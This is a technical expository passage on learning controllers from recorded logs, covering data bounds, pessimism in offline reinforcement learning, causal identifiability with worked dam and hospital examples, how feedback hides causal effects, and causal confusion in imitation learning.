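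Suppose that the designers have $N$ independent recorded runs. The excess cost is the difference between the average running cost of their controller and that of the best one. Lee and colleagues proved that, once $N$ is large enough, every learning algorithm has an excess cost of at least

$$\frac{1}{4N}\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(H\,\mathcal I^{-1}\big)$$

for some plant very close to the one of interest. Including the nearby plants rules out an algorithm that ignores the data and happens to output the right answer.

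Here $H$ is the curvature of the cost, not the number of stages as before. It measures how fast the cost rises when the controller is designed with slightly wrong parameters. $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one run determines those parameters. With a single unknown parameter, the bound is $H/(4N\mathcal I)$. A parameter that the log determines poorly does little harm if the cost is flat in that direction, but raises the cost substantially if it is steep. The usual method is to fit a model by maximum likelihood and design the controller as if the model were exact. This eventually comes within a factor of two of the bound, as long as the resulting controller is stabilising.

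In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle had shown that an LQG controller can be arbitrarily sensitive to errors in the model. Lee and colleagues built a similar example with two state variables, one measurement, and one unknown number, the strength of the action. A setting $\sigma$ is both the variance of the sensor noise and the price of using the control. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the cost of the best controller approaches a finite constant, and so does the Fisher information when a fixed stabilising controller collects the data. The curvature, however, grows as

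$$H \approx 2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}.$$

The excess cost is therefore proportional to $1/(N\sigma^{3/2})$. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 100, the designers need 1,000 times as many runs to keep the excess cost the same. A better sensor and a smaller penalty on control effort make learning harder because they encourage a very aggressive controller. This leaves the closed loop close to instability, where a small error in the assumed strength of the action has a large effect.

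Lee and colleagues describe the example as contrived. They also found a version in which the plant is stable without any control. Its curvature grows at the same rate, but the constant is 2.53 instead of 2048, so the amount of data needed depends heavily on the plant. Designers can reduce the sensitivity by pretending that the sensor is noisier than it is, which makes the controller more cautious, but they give up some performance that abundant data would have made possible.

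In another example, as a design parameter $s$ of the sensor grows, the curvature rises as $86s$ and the information falls as $18.6/s^2$, so the number of runs needed grows as $s^3$. Adding strong random variations to the recorded actions raised the information to about $17{,}600/s^2$, almost 950 times as much, but it still fell as $1/s^2$.

Lee and colleagues also describe the case in which a fixed feedback rule gives no information about a parameter that affects the cost. The plant with $u=-0.7x$ is a small example. Their bound applies only to logs with positive information in the relevant directions. Without that information, the excess cost need not shrink at all as runs accumulate.

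### Pessimism

If nobody can add variations to the log, the designers can make the learner avoid actions and states the log covers poorly. This principle, called pessimism, is the main response to poor coverage in offline reinforcement learning.

A single decision shows how it works. Suppose that the operators used three gate openings ahead of similar storms, and that the designers scored each result between 0 and 1:

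| Gate opening | Times used | Average score | Margin of error | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 100 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Large | 4 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality and are wide enough that all three hold at once with at least 95% probability. A learner that compares only the averages picks the large opening, whose average comes from just four storms. A pessimistic learner subtracts the margin from each average and picks the small opening, which has the highest lower limit.

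For a policy that acts many times, one version of the method goes as follows:

1. Collect all the candidate models or value functions that fit the log to within the expected statistical error.
2. For each possible policy, compute its value under the least favourable candidate that remains.
3. Choose the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.

Another version estimates values backwards through time, as usual, but subtracts a penalty from the value of each state and action at every step. The penalty is larger where the log has less relevant data. Penalizing an action also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to it, so the learner avoids those too.

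If the lower limits are valid, the chosen policy is guaranteed to fall short of any other policy by at most the amount by which the method underestimated that other policy. Jiang and Xie show that the bound on this shortfall has the same form as the earlier error bound, with $C_\pi$ evaluated only for the comparison policy. A method that chooses by point estimates needs the log to cover every policy it might choose, because a single overestimate can make it choose a poor one. With pessimism, the method can do nearly as well as any single policy that the log covers well. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) and Steier both report that, for finite numbers of states, theorists have settled how much data the model-based version needs, up to minor factors.

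In the one-state plant, a pessimistic designer with the original log would choose $k=0.7$ and copy the operators, since any other setting is unstable for some plant that fits the log. After 2,500 steps with small random variations, the designer might estimate that $b$ is 1, give or take 0.4. The same pessimistic designer would then choose $k = 1.2$, which has the best worst case. The size of the factor is at most 0.2 for any $b$ in that range, compared with 0.5 under the operators.

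### What pessimism gives up

A pessimistic learner no longer aims to find the best possible policy. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, states that when the data cover a single policy, the goal becomes to perform comparably to that policy. In the table, the large gate opening may be the best action, but a pessimistic learner will never use it, so its true value will stay unknown. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) separates the loss into three parts: what the learner forgoes by avoiding unsupported actions, the error in its estimated values, and the loss caused by the penalty. Having every good action in the log removes only the first part.

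A pessimistic policy can perform worse than the operators, because their worst-case score may be low even when their actual performance is good. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that avoids this by maximising the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. If the reference is the behaviour policy, the new policy is never worse, provided that the true plant is among the models that remain. For a dam, this guarantee is probably more useful than a guarantee of being close to an unknown optimum.

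The guarantee depends on valid margins of error, which are hard to obtain for neural networks. Practitioners often compute penalties from a network's last layer, or penalise the policy for choosing actions that the operators seldom chose, but Jiang and Xie explain that neither method preserves the guarantee. One reason is that small departures from the operators' behaviour compound. If a policy may make each action up to twice as likely as it was under the operators, some sequences of 30 actions can become about a billion times as likely.

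Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and, if it is poor, holding the policy back until more data are available. This is a sensible filter, but the estimate is least reliable where it matters most, because the states a new policy would reach depend on dynamics that the log may not determine. At a water level higher than any on record, every gate position is equally uncovered, so a penalty for poor coverage does not favor any of them.

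The penalty also shrinks as similar rows accumulate, whether or not those rows show what the action did. The log has many days when the operators opened the gate before a storm, so a pessimistic learner would treat the effect of opening it as well known, even though the log lacks the forecasts behind those decisions.

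## Why recorded data cannot verify causal structure

If a dam's operators opened the gate when they expected a storm, their log mixes the effect of the gate with the effect of the weather. A longer log contains the same mixture. To separate the two effects, a controller's designers need assumptions about what causes what, and the log cannot confirm those assumptions.

### Seeing an open gate and opening it

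*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes cause and effect with a structural causal model. Each variable in the model has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors, which lie outside the model and follow a probability distribution. A causal graph shows this structure, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

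An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, $do(\text{open})$ replaces the function for the gate with the constant "open" and leaves every other function unchanged. $P(\text{danger}\mid\text{open})$ is the share of dangerous days among the days when the operators chose to open the gate. $P(\text{danger}\mid do(\text{open}))$ is the share of days that would be dangerous if somebody opened the gate every day, whatever the forecast.

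To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the designers reduce each day to two entries: whether the operators opened the gate, and whether the water reached a dangerous level over the next two days. Storms come on 20% of days. Thanks to the telephone forecasts, the operators open the gate ahead of 90% of storms, and they also open it on 10% of dry days. Over 10,000 days, this gives:

| Weather and gate | Days | Dangerous days | Share |
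|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, open | 1,800 | 540 | 30% |
| Storm, closed | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Dry, open | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Dry, closed | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |

Opening the gate halves the danger in both kinds of weather. But the two-entry log has no weather column, so the designers see only the totals. The gate was open on 2,600 days, 548 of them dangerous (21.1%), and closed on 7,400 days, 264 of them dangerous (3.6%). The open gate therefore looks about six times as dangerous as the closed one.

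Under an intervention, storms would still come on 20% of days, whatever the gate's position:

$$P(\text{danger}\mid do(\text{open})) = 0.2\times 0.30 + 0.8\times 0.01 = 6.8\%$$

$$P(\text{danger}\mid do(\text{closed})) = 0.2\times 0.60 + 0.8\times 0.02 = 13.6\%$$

The ranking in the log is wrong because 69% of the open-gate days were storm days, compared with 3% of the closed-gate days. The storm is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and its outcome, but it was not measured. The operators' practice led to danger on 8.1% of days. A learner that chose the action with the better record would keep the gate shut and raise that to 13.6%.

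### A second model with the same log

A different, hypothetical reservoir has no storms. Its operators open the gate on 26% of days for reasons unrelated to the water. Opening the gate somehow raises the chance of a dangerous level from 3.6% to 21.1%.

The two reservoirs produce the same log. In both, the gate is open and danger follows on 5.48% of days, open and no danger follows on 20.52%, closed and danger follows on 2.64%, and closed and no danger follows on 71.36%. But in the reservoir without storms, the probability of danger is 21.1% under $do(\text{open})$ and 3.6% under $do(\text{closed})$, so the advice is to keep the gate closed, the opposite of the advice for the reservoir with storms.

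Models like these are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same distribution of recorded data, though they may differ under intervention. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) calls a causal quantity identified if every permitted model that produces the observed distribution gives the same value for it. Whether an effect is identified therefore depends on which models the analyst allows. If both reservoirs are allowed, the effect of the gate is not identified even with an infinitely long log, which would only give the four percentages exactly.

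Testing on held-out data does not help either, because both models predict those data equally well. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the hue always tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind, but when the experimenters edited a single digit so that shape and hue disagreed, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The paper also proves that any learner's worst-case error under intervention is at least half the largest disagreement among the models that fit the data. This minimum doesn't fall to zero as the sample grows if the observed conditions can never produce the cases on which those models differ.

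### How general the problem is

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first layer covers associations, such as how often danger follows an open gate. The second covers interventions, and the third covers counterfactuals, such as whether last Tuesday's flood would still have happened if the operators had opened the gate.

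The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer of the hierarchy do not determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The proof covers models with a finite number of variables and no causal loops. A control loop can take this form if each time step has its own variables.

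Associations in recorded data never determine the results of all interventions. For any causal model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that produces the same data but gives a different result under some intervention. The second model can have a single hidden factor that drives all the recorded variables if they are related, or an effect that does not appear in the data if they are unrelated. In one example, half of all patients receive a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover, so treatment and recovery appear independent. In the first model, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it would cure a quarter of all patients, but those patients never receive it under the usual practice. Treating everybody would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

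The theorem implies that some, but not all, causal questions remain unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it is not a general impossibility result, because researchers can often determine an effect by combining data with partial knowledge of the causal graph.

That raises the question of whether data could confirm the extra knowledge. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions:

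1. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of accepting it stays below a fixed limit at every sample size.
2. If it is true, the probability of accepting it approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

The argument uses an earlier theorem that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when the distributions that satisfy it form an open set in the weak topology. Roughly, this means that if the hypothesis is true of one distribution, it is also true of every sufficiently similar one. The hypothesis that two variables are dependent meets this requirement, but the hypothesis that they are independent does not, because a distribution with a very weak dependence can be arbitrarily similar to one with none.

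In the reservoir example, the designers want to verify that no hidden factor influences both the gate and the danger. This hypothesis is false in the model with storms and true in the model without them. Since both models generate the same log, any test on the log accepts the hypothesis equally often under both. No test can therefore reliably accept the hypothesis when it is true and reject it when it is false.

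Ibeling and Icard's main theorem concerns the next step, from interventions to counterfactuals. They proved that any assumption strong enough to support arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from observations and experiments cannot itself be verified, even with unlimited experiments. This limits what investigators can conclude after an accident. Suppose that danger follows half the time, whether the gate is open or closed. The same results would appear if the gate never made a difference, or if it decided the outcome every day, with an open gate safe on half of the days and a closed gate safe on the others.

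*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much causal information is missing from recorded data by counting the extra bits needed to describe the results of interventions to somebody who already knows the data's distribution exactly. In one construction, $n$ on-off variables form a tree. The root is random, and every other variable copies its parent. In the data, the variables are all on or all off, whatever the shape of the tree. Forcing one variable off also switches off its descendants and leaves the rest random, so interventions reveal the shape. There are $n^{n-1}$ such trees, so with ten variables there are a billion possibilities, and specifying the right one takes about 30 bits.

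In a second construction, a root variable drives two layers of $m$ variables each, and any of the $m^2$ possible links between the layers may be present or absent. The gap is about $m^2$ bits. If the links are random, a learner with any amount of recorded data has a probability of at most $2^{-m^2}$ of correctly predicting the results of all single-variable interventions. For $m=10$ (21 variables), that is less than one in $10^{30}$.

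These systems are artificial because their variables copy one another perfectly, and far less knowledge may be missing in a real plant. But they show that the missing knowledge can grow as the square of the number of variables, even when the recorded data are simple to describe.

### What causal discovery adds

Causal discovery methods try to infer the causal graph from data. The classic ones test which variables are related, and which of those relations disappear among cases where a third variable has the same value.

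Three variables $X$, $Y$ and $W$ might form the chain $X\to Y\to W$, the reversed chain $X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow W$, or the fork $X\leftarrow Y\to W$. In all three, $X$ and $W$ are related, but they are independent among cases with the same $Y$. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and tests of independence cannot distinguish them. In Ni's example, the relations are linear with Gaussian noise, and the forward chain has $Y = bX + \text{noise}$ and $W = cY + \text{noise}$. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $W$ by $bc$ in the forward chain, but has no effect on $W$ in the reversed chain or the fork.

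In a collider, $X\to Y\leftarrow W$, by contrast, $X$ and $W$ are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same $Y$. Discovery methods can recognise colliders and sometimes use them to work out the direction of other arrows. With only two columns, such as the gate and the danger, there is no third variable to compare, so these methods can detect a relation but not its direction.

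They also rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. A drug that raised blood pressure directly and lowered it by the same amount through the kidneys would violate faithfulness, because the drug would appear unrelated to blood pressure. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but feedback controllers are designed to come close to it. In a finite sample, near-cancellation is enough to make a test miss the dependence.

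*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four variables in which three paths from the first variable to the last cancel exactly. The standard PC algorithm then gets some arrows wrong, even if it has the exact distribution. The same distribution could have come from a graph for which PC's answer is right and a different independence is the coincidence, so the data cannot show which answer is correct.

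Their own algorithm marks such arrows as ambiguous. Under a much weaker form of faithfulness, it limits the expected share of false discoveries to

$$(\Delta + 1)\,\alpha + p,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the graph, $\alpha$ is the significance level of the tests, and $p$ is the probability that a preliminary step misses a link. With four neighbours, and with $\alpha$ and $p$ both at 1%, the limit is 6%. The guarantee applies to linear relations with Gaussian noise and no unmeasured confounders.

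Other methods use more than independences. In a linear system with independent non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, the data determine every arrow. If an analyst fits the effect as a linear function of the cause, the residual (what the fit leaves over) is independent of the cause. Fitting in the wrong direction gives a residual that is uncorrelated with the predictor but still depends on it. If the noise is Gaussian, the residual is independent in both directions, so the analyst can't use it to tell them apart. Assuming that all the noise terms have equal variance can also determine the arrows, but Ni points out that merely changing the units of one variable can make that assumption false.

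The data can count against some of these assumptions. Residuals can show that a relation is curved or that the noise is not Gaussian, and further independence tests can expose some violations of faithfulness, though others are undetectable. The absence of hidden common causes is harder to test, because an analyst who may choose a hidden value for every row can always construct a "confounder" that accounts for the relations in the data, even when none exists. *We Are Not Your Real Parents* (2019) describes this assumption as the most troublesome in practice. Genin reports in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* that causal direction is statistically decidable in linear non-Gaussian systems without hidden confounders, and shows that this fails if hidden confounders may be present.

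### Agreement across hospitals

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, worked out what can be established when hospitals with different habits all show the same relation between patients' records and outcomes. It is natural to attribute the relation to biology, which the hospitals share, so comparing several sites looks like a way around the problem.

Clinical records have the same weakness as the reservoir's log, because human judgement shaped them but is missing from them. A record contains a blood lactate value only if a clinician ordered the test. If that choice depends on the patient's condition, nobody can recover the distribution of lactate among untested patients from the record. Analysts often enter a code such as −1 where there is no result, so the lactate column also shows which patients clinicians chose to test.

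In the cross-site test, a learned model condenses each patient's record into a summary, and the analyst compares outcomes between hospitals among patients with the same summary. Shahin and colleagues prove that the outcomes must agree if three conditions all hold:

1. Given a patient's true physiology, the outcome has the same probability at every hospital. They call this biological invariance.
2. Once the physiology and the hospital are known, neither the summary nor the decision to order a test carries further information about the outcome.
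3. Patients with the same summary have the same mix of true conditions at every hospital.

If the outcomes reliably differ, at least one condition is false, but the test does not show which. Shahin and colleagues illustrate this with two hospital systems, A and B, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An algorithm flags patients as high-risk for sepsis, and the outcome is death within 30 days. In the first model the hospitals have different patients and identical biology, while in the second they have different care.

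| Quantity (A, B) | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Error rate of the flag | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Mortality with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Mortality without sepsis | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |

In the first model, 30 of every 100 patients at A have sepsis, and A flags 27 of them along with 7 of the other 70. So 27 of every 34 flagged patients at A have sepsis, compared with 21 of every 22 at B. Because a larger share of B's flagged patients have sepsis, mortality among flagged patients is 77.3% at B and 67.6% at A, a gap of 9.6 percentage points, even though sepsis is equally deadly at both. The second model produces exactly the same records, but there the flag is always right and B's patients fare worse because of their care. Moving a patient with sepsis from A to B would leave the risk of death unchanged in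 the first model and raise it by 9.6 percentage points in the second.

About 340 flagged patients per hospital are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not help show which model is correct.

Agreement between hospitals does not prove biological invariance either. Shahin and colleagues show that a model in which biology differs between sites can also produce agreement, if the differences cancel among patients with the same summary. Because this cancellation would have to be an exact coincidence, they accept that repeated agreement supports the three conditions jointly. They recommend reporting results as consistent or inconsistent with that joint hypothesis, not as evidence about biology alone.

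Designers who pool the logs of ten dams have a similar problem. If storms are equally frequent at every dam and all the operators respond to forecasts in the same way, every log will show 21.1% danger with the gate open and 3.6% with it closed. The logs would match because they share the same confounding.

Extra measurements can show whether the biology is the same at both hospitals. Suppose both test every patient with the same assay, and it captures all the physiology relevant to the outcome. We could then compare outcomes between the hospitals for patients with the same result. In the first model, the test would reveal the sepsis rates of 30% and 70%, the 10% error in the flag, and the equal mortality.

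Two imperfect tests can be enough if the physiology has only two states, such as sepsis and no sepsis, and the hospitals have different shares of each. Both hospitals must give both tests to every patient, and each test must be better than chance and equally accurate at the two sites. Given the patient's true state, the tests' errors must also be independent of each other and of the outcome. There are then six unknowns, a sepsis rate for each hospital and two error rates for each test, and the test results supply six independent proportions to determine them. The difference in patient mix that caused the ambiguity earlier makes identification possible here.

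A partial remedy is to measure the flag's error rate in a separate study. If biology is the same at both sites and the flag's error rates are symmetric, only an error rate of 10% reproduces all the data in the example. A validation study that found 2% would be evidence against shared biology. Each remedy still rests on assumptions that cannot be checked from the records, but most of these concern how laboratory tests behave, which laboratories can study directly.

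### When engineers know the structure

Control engineers can object that they rarely start with two unlabeled columns of data. Anyone who knows about dams would reject the model that omits storms, because opening the gate lets water out and cannot raise the level behind it.

Even when the direction of the effect is known, the log does not determine its size. Suppose that a closed gate leads to danger in 33% of storms and on 2.75% of dry days, instead of 60% and 2%. The log stays the same, because the 7,400 closed-gate days still include 264 dangerous ones, but $do(\text{closed})$ now gives 8.8%. With 96% and 1%, the log is again the same, and $do(\text{closed})$ gives 20%. In every case, opening the gate never increases the danger, and $do(\text{open})$ gives 6.8%. Opening the gate also wastes stored water, so the designers need to know whether it would reduce the danger by 2 percentage points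 or 13.

The full log is much more useful because it includes the inflow, through which storms raise the reservoir. The designers can hold the recorded inflow after each decision fixed and use conservation of mass to calculate the level that a different gate position would have produced. They don't need the forecasts for this, but they do need an accurate release function. They also need to know, from outside the log, that the gate doesn't affect the inflow and that whatever prompted the operators' decisions affects the level only through the inflow and the gate. A learner that just averages later rewards over days with the same level, season and recent inflow doesn't use this knowledge, so the coming storms still bias its estimates.

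Physics is therefore enough when engineers can model the whole path from the action to the outcome and have recorded the disturbances that act along it. The balancing robot's motor comes close to meeting these conditions, but a patient does not, and neither did the sugar mill, where engineers had been confident for years that closing the flap reduced the torque.

Engineers may instead know every input to the past controller. According to *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (2012), all causal effects are identifiable if the graph is known and there are no unmeasured variables. Often less is enough. If $z$ contains everything that the past controller used to choose its action $x$, then for an outcome $y$

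$$P(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z).$$

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example. In the records, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet survival would be 25% if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did. The drug helps only the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Nobody can observe the resistance, but it causes hypertension in most patients who have it and in no others. Physicians prescribe the drug mainly for hypertension, so the patients who take it are mostly those it helps.

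Hypertension is the only link between resistance and the prescription, so recording hypertension is enough. Among patients who took the drug, all of those with hypertension survived, as did 1.6% of those without it. Since 23.75% of the population has hypertension, the formula gives $0.2375\times 1 + 0.7625\times 0.016 \approx 0.25$, the correct survival rate for treating everyone. The physicians' practice achieved 44% survival, better than either uniform rule, so a designer who compared only the two uniform rules would have missed the best policy in the records.

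*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows that, for certain known causal graphs, an effect is identifiable even if hidden factors influenced the past actions. For example, suppose the dam's log recorded both the order to open the gate and the water released, and the gate sometimes jammed for reasons unrelated to the weather. Comparing days when the gate jammed with days when it worked, under the same order, would reveal the effect of the release. This requires knowing that the jams were unrelated to the weather.

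Even a correct graph is not always enough to predict the results of interventions. Emadi constructed systems of $2m$ variables in which pairs share a hidden cause. Someone who knows all the arrows and which pairs share a cause still lacks $m$ bits of information about the results of interventions. The data determine the result of every intervention if the graph is known, the noise terms are independent, and every combination of values has a positive probability.

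Human dam operators often act on unrecorded forecasts, so nobody can be sure of having listed every input to their decisions. An automatic controller with documented and logged inputs avoids this problem, because no hidden factor can have influenced its actions. But if its action is a fixed function of those inputs, the log never contains two different actions for the same inputs. The formula then requires probabilities that cannot be estimated from the log. The same problem arose with the plant where $u=-0.7x$, and nobody could tell from the log even whether the action pushed the state up or down.

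## How feedback hides causes and misleads imitation

A good feedback controller routinely violates faithfulness, the assumption that causal discovery methods rely on, because it is designed to cancel the effects of disturbances. Feedback also complicates imitation, because an expert's past actions leave traces in the observations that a policy learns from.

### A heater with no visible effect

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that we can read as a heating system. $P$ is the room temperature, $R$ is the thermostat setting, $O$ is the heater's output, and $D$ is everything else that affects the temperature, such as the weather. Two equations connect them:

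$$\dot O = k(R-P), \qquad P = O + D$$

The first equation describes the controller. $\dot O$ is the rate of change of the output, so the heater turns up while the room is too cold and down while it is too warm. Engineers call this an integrating controller because its output is the running total of past errors. The second equation describes the plant, where the effects of the heater and the weather add together.

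Kennaway held $R$ at 0 and set $k$ to 100, which lets the controller correct a sudden change in about 0.01 seconds. He made $D$ vary randomly but smoothly, over about a second. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds, with a million time steps, gave these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $O$ and $P$ | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| $D$ and $P$ | Yes | 0.043 |
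| $D$ and $O$ | No, only through $P$ | −0.999 |

The correlation is close to zero where there is a direct link and almost perfect where there is none. A short derivation explains all three numbers:

1. With $R = 0$, the first equation gives $P = -\dot O/k$. The temperature error is proportional to the rate at which the heater's output is changing.
2. The average of $O\dot O$ over a run of length $T$ is $\big(O(T)^2 - O(0)^2\big)/2T$. Since $O$ stays within limits, this average shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. $O$ and $P$ are therefore uncorrelated in the long run, for any $k$ and any disturbance that keeps $O$ within limits.
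3. Since $D = P - O$ and the two terms on the right are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of $D$. It follows that the correlation of $D$ with $P$ is $\sigma_P/\sigma_D$, and that of $D$ with $O$ is $-\sigma_O/\sigma_D$, where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation.

In the simulation, $D$ varied 23.2 times as much as $P$. Step 3 then gives $1/23.2 = 0.043$ and $-0.999$, which match the simulated values. A better controller would bring them closer to 0 and −1.

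An analyst who fitted a line to $P$ against $O$ would conclude that the heater does not affect the temperature, although an extra unit of heat raises it by one unit. A discovery method could make a worse mistake, because $O$ and $P$ are unrelated overall but related among moments with the same $D$, which is the pattern that identifies a collider. If the method also detected the weak link between $D$ and $P$, it would infer that the heater and the room temperature both cause the weather. Kennaway points out that the data from each of his examples are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the true one.

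More data would not help, because the zero correlation between $O$ and $P$ is not a sampling error. It also doesn't depend on a lucky choice of parameters, unlike in the drug example, where the two effects on blood pressure happened to cancel. Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length, but the true correlation between $D$ and $P$ is, by step 3, small and positive. A much longer run would detect that correlation but still wouldn't reveal the heater's effect on the room.

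### Can better data recover the cause?

An analyst can learn more from the order of events than from a correlation between values at the same instant. From one time step to the next, $O$ changes by an amount exactly proportional to $P$, so an analyst with fast enough data could recover the first equation. But that equation is the old controller's rule, and the designers of a new controller need the second one, which describes how the room responds to heat.

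Many logs also take readings too infrequently to reveal how variables are related. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage. If the voltage varies randomly over about a second and an analyst samples less often than that, the readings form a shapeless cloud, and the analyst can't find the relation with any measure of dependence. A daily log of a gate that responds within an hour has the same weakness.

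Imperfect control doesn't reveal the heater's effect either. When Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller's response, the pattern of correlations changed, but $O$ and $P$ stayed uncorrelated because step 2 doesn't rely on good control, though it does rely on an integrating controller and a fixed setting. With the rule $u=-0.7x$ from the earlier example, the correlation between state and action is −1, but it comes entirely from the controller's rule.

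Changing the setting is more useful. When Kennaway let $R$ vary as much as $D$ and independently of it, the correlation between $O$ and $P$ rose to 0.718. But this hid another causal link, because $O$ now had a correlation of −0.002 with the error $R-P$, the only quantity $O$ directly depends on.

Measuring all the disturbances would solve the problem, because $O + D$ equals $P$ exactly. But when Kennaway hid a part of $D$ that accounted for a tenth of its variance, the correlation between $P$ and the sum of $O$ and the measured disturbances fell from 1 to 0.132. The hidden part's standard deviation was still about seven times that of $P$, because the controller was holding $P$ almost constant.

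Deliberate random variations in the action distinguished the two plants in the earlier example, but slow variations are less informative here because the controller cancels them like any other disturbance. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat barely warms it because the heating turns down, and the rest of the room gets colder. He suggests using this behaviour to test for a controller. If something that should affect a variable leaves it unchanged, a controller is probably holding that variable in place.

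### A policy that never brakes

Behaviour cloning doesn't require knowing what an action does to the plant, but a good clone has to respond to whatever caused the expert's actions, and feedback can hide those causes too.

Suppose a driver's log has ten rows per second, each marked "brake" or "no brake", and the driver repeats the previous action in 95% of rows. If the previous action is one of the policy's inputs, the rule "do the same again" is 95% accurate on the log. It is wrong only in the rows where the driver started or stopped braking, which are the ones that matter most. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own, so a car that sets off without braking will never brake. A policy that watched the road and matched the driver in 90% of rows would score worse on the log but drive much better.

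A policy suffers from causal confusion when it relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of on what causes them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem when the misleading input is the previous action, which is a common case. The previous action need not be a separate input, since a policy can often infer it from a car's speed or from two successive video frames.

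*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the idea of causal confusion in imitation. It describes a cloned driving policy whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the road, and it drives well.

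To test this, they trained identical networks on several simulated control tasks and video games. Each task had two versions, only one of which showed the learner the previous action. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the policies that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance, while those that did needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, seeing the previous action even improved the score on held-out data while making play worse.

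De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results for driving in a realistic video game. Giving a policy the car's recent path lowered its prediction error on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834. But the policy then drove 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

Their remedy treats each input as either a cause or a distraction, trains one network that can work with any selection of causes, and then runs it to find which selection earns the highest reward. This took tens of trial runs on two of the simple control tasks. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead relies on being able to choose the system's starting state. Under certain assumptions, its algorithm never discards an input that influences the expert. Neither remedy works from a log alone, because both need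 access to the system.

### New goals and human gaze

Ordinary driving data make it hard to detect when a planner is copying the car's recent motion, because a car's next few seconds usually continue its last one. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a benchmark that keeps the first second of a real recording and changes the destination. They searched the lane map for other destinations the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which expanded 3,888 recorded scenarios to about 9,100.

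In simulation, a planner trained by imitation reached 51.0% of the original destinations but only 30.8% of the expanded set, even though the experimenters let it pick whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the goal. A planner trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning reached 58.0% and 49.6%. On the expanded set, however, it collided more often than the imitation planner (22.3% of scenarios versus 15.6%) and left the road more often (26.8% versus 8.9%).

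The drop from 51.0% to 30.8% probably overstates the copycat problem, because the imitation planner never receives the destination as an input and could miss a new destination without copying anything. The combined method does receive the destination, so the comparison between the two methods is also uneven.

Another approach is to record where the expert looks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked players' eyes during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. They trained a network to predict the players' actions, and also penalized it when its strongest activations fell outside where the players had looked. The network needs no eye tracking once trained.

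The gaze penalty improved on plain cloning by an average of 13.0% across the games, and by 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action. In Demon Attack, for example, displaying the previous action cut the clone's score from 734 to 263, and the gaze penalty raised it to 437. In a driving simulator, the improvement was about 8%.

Gaze helps here because players have no reason to look at the displayed action. It helps less when the misleading information is in how the scene changes over time, because an expert may look at the same objects that reveal the previous action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem.

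### When the shortcut solves the training problem exactly

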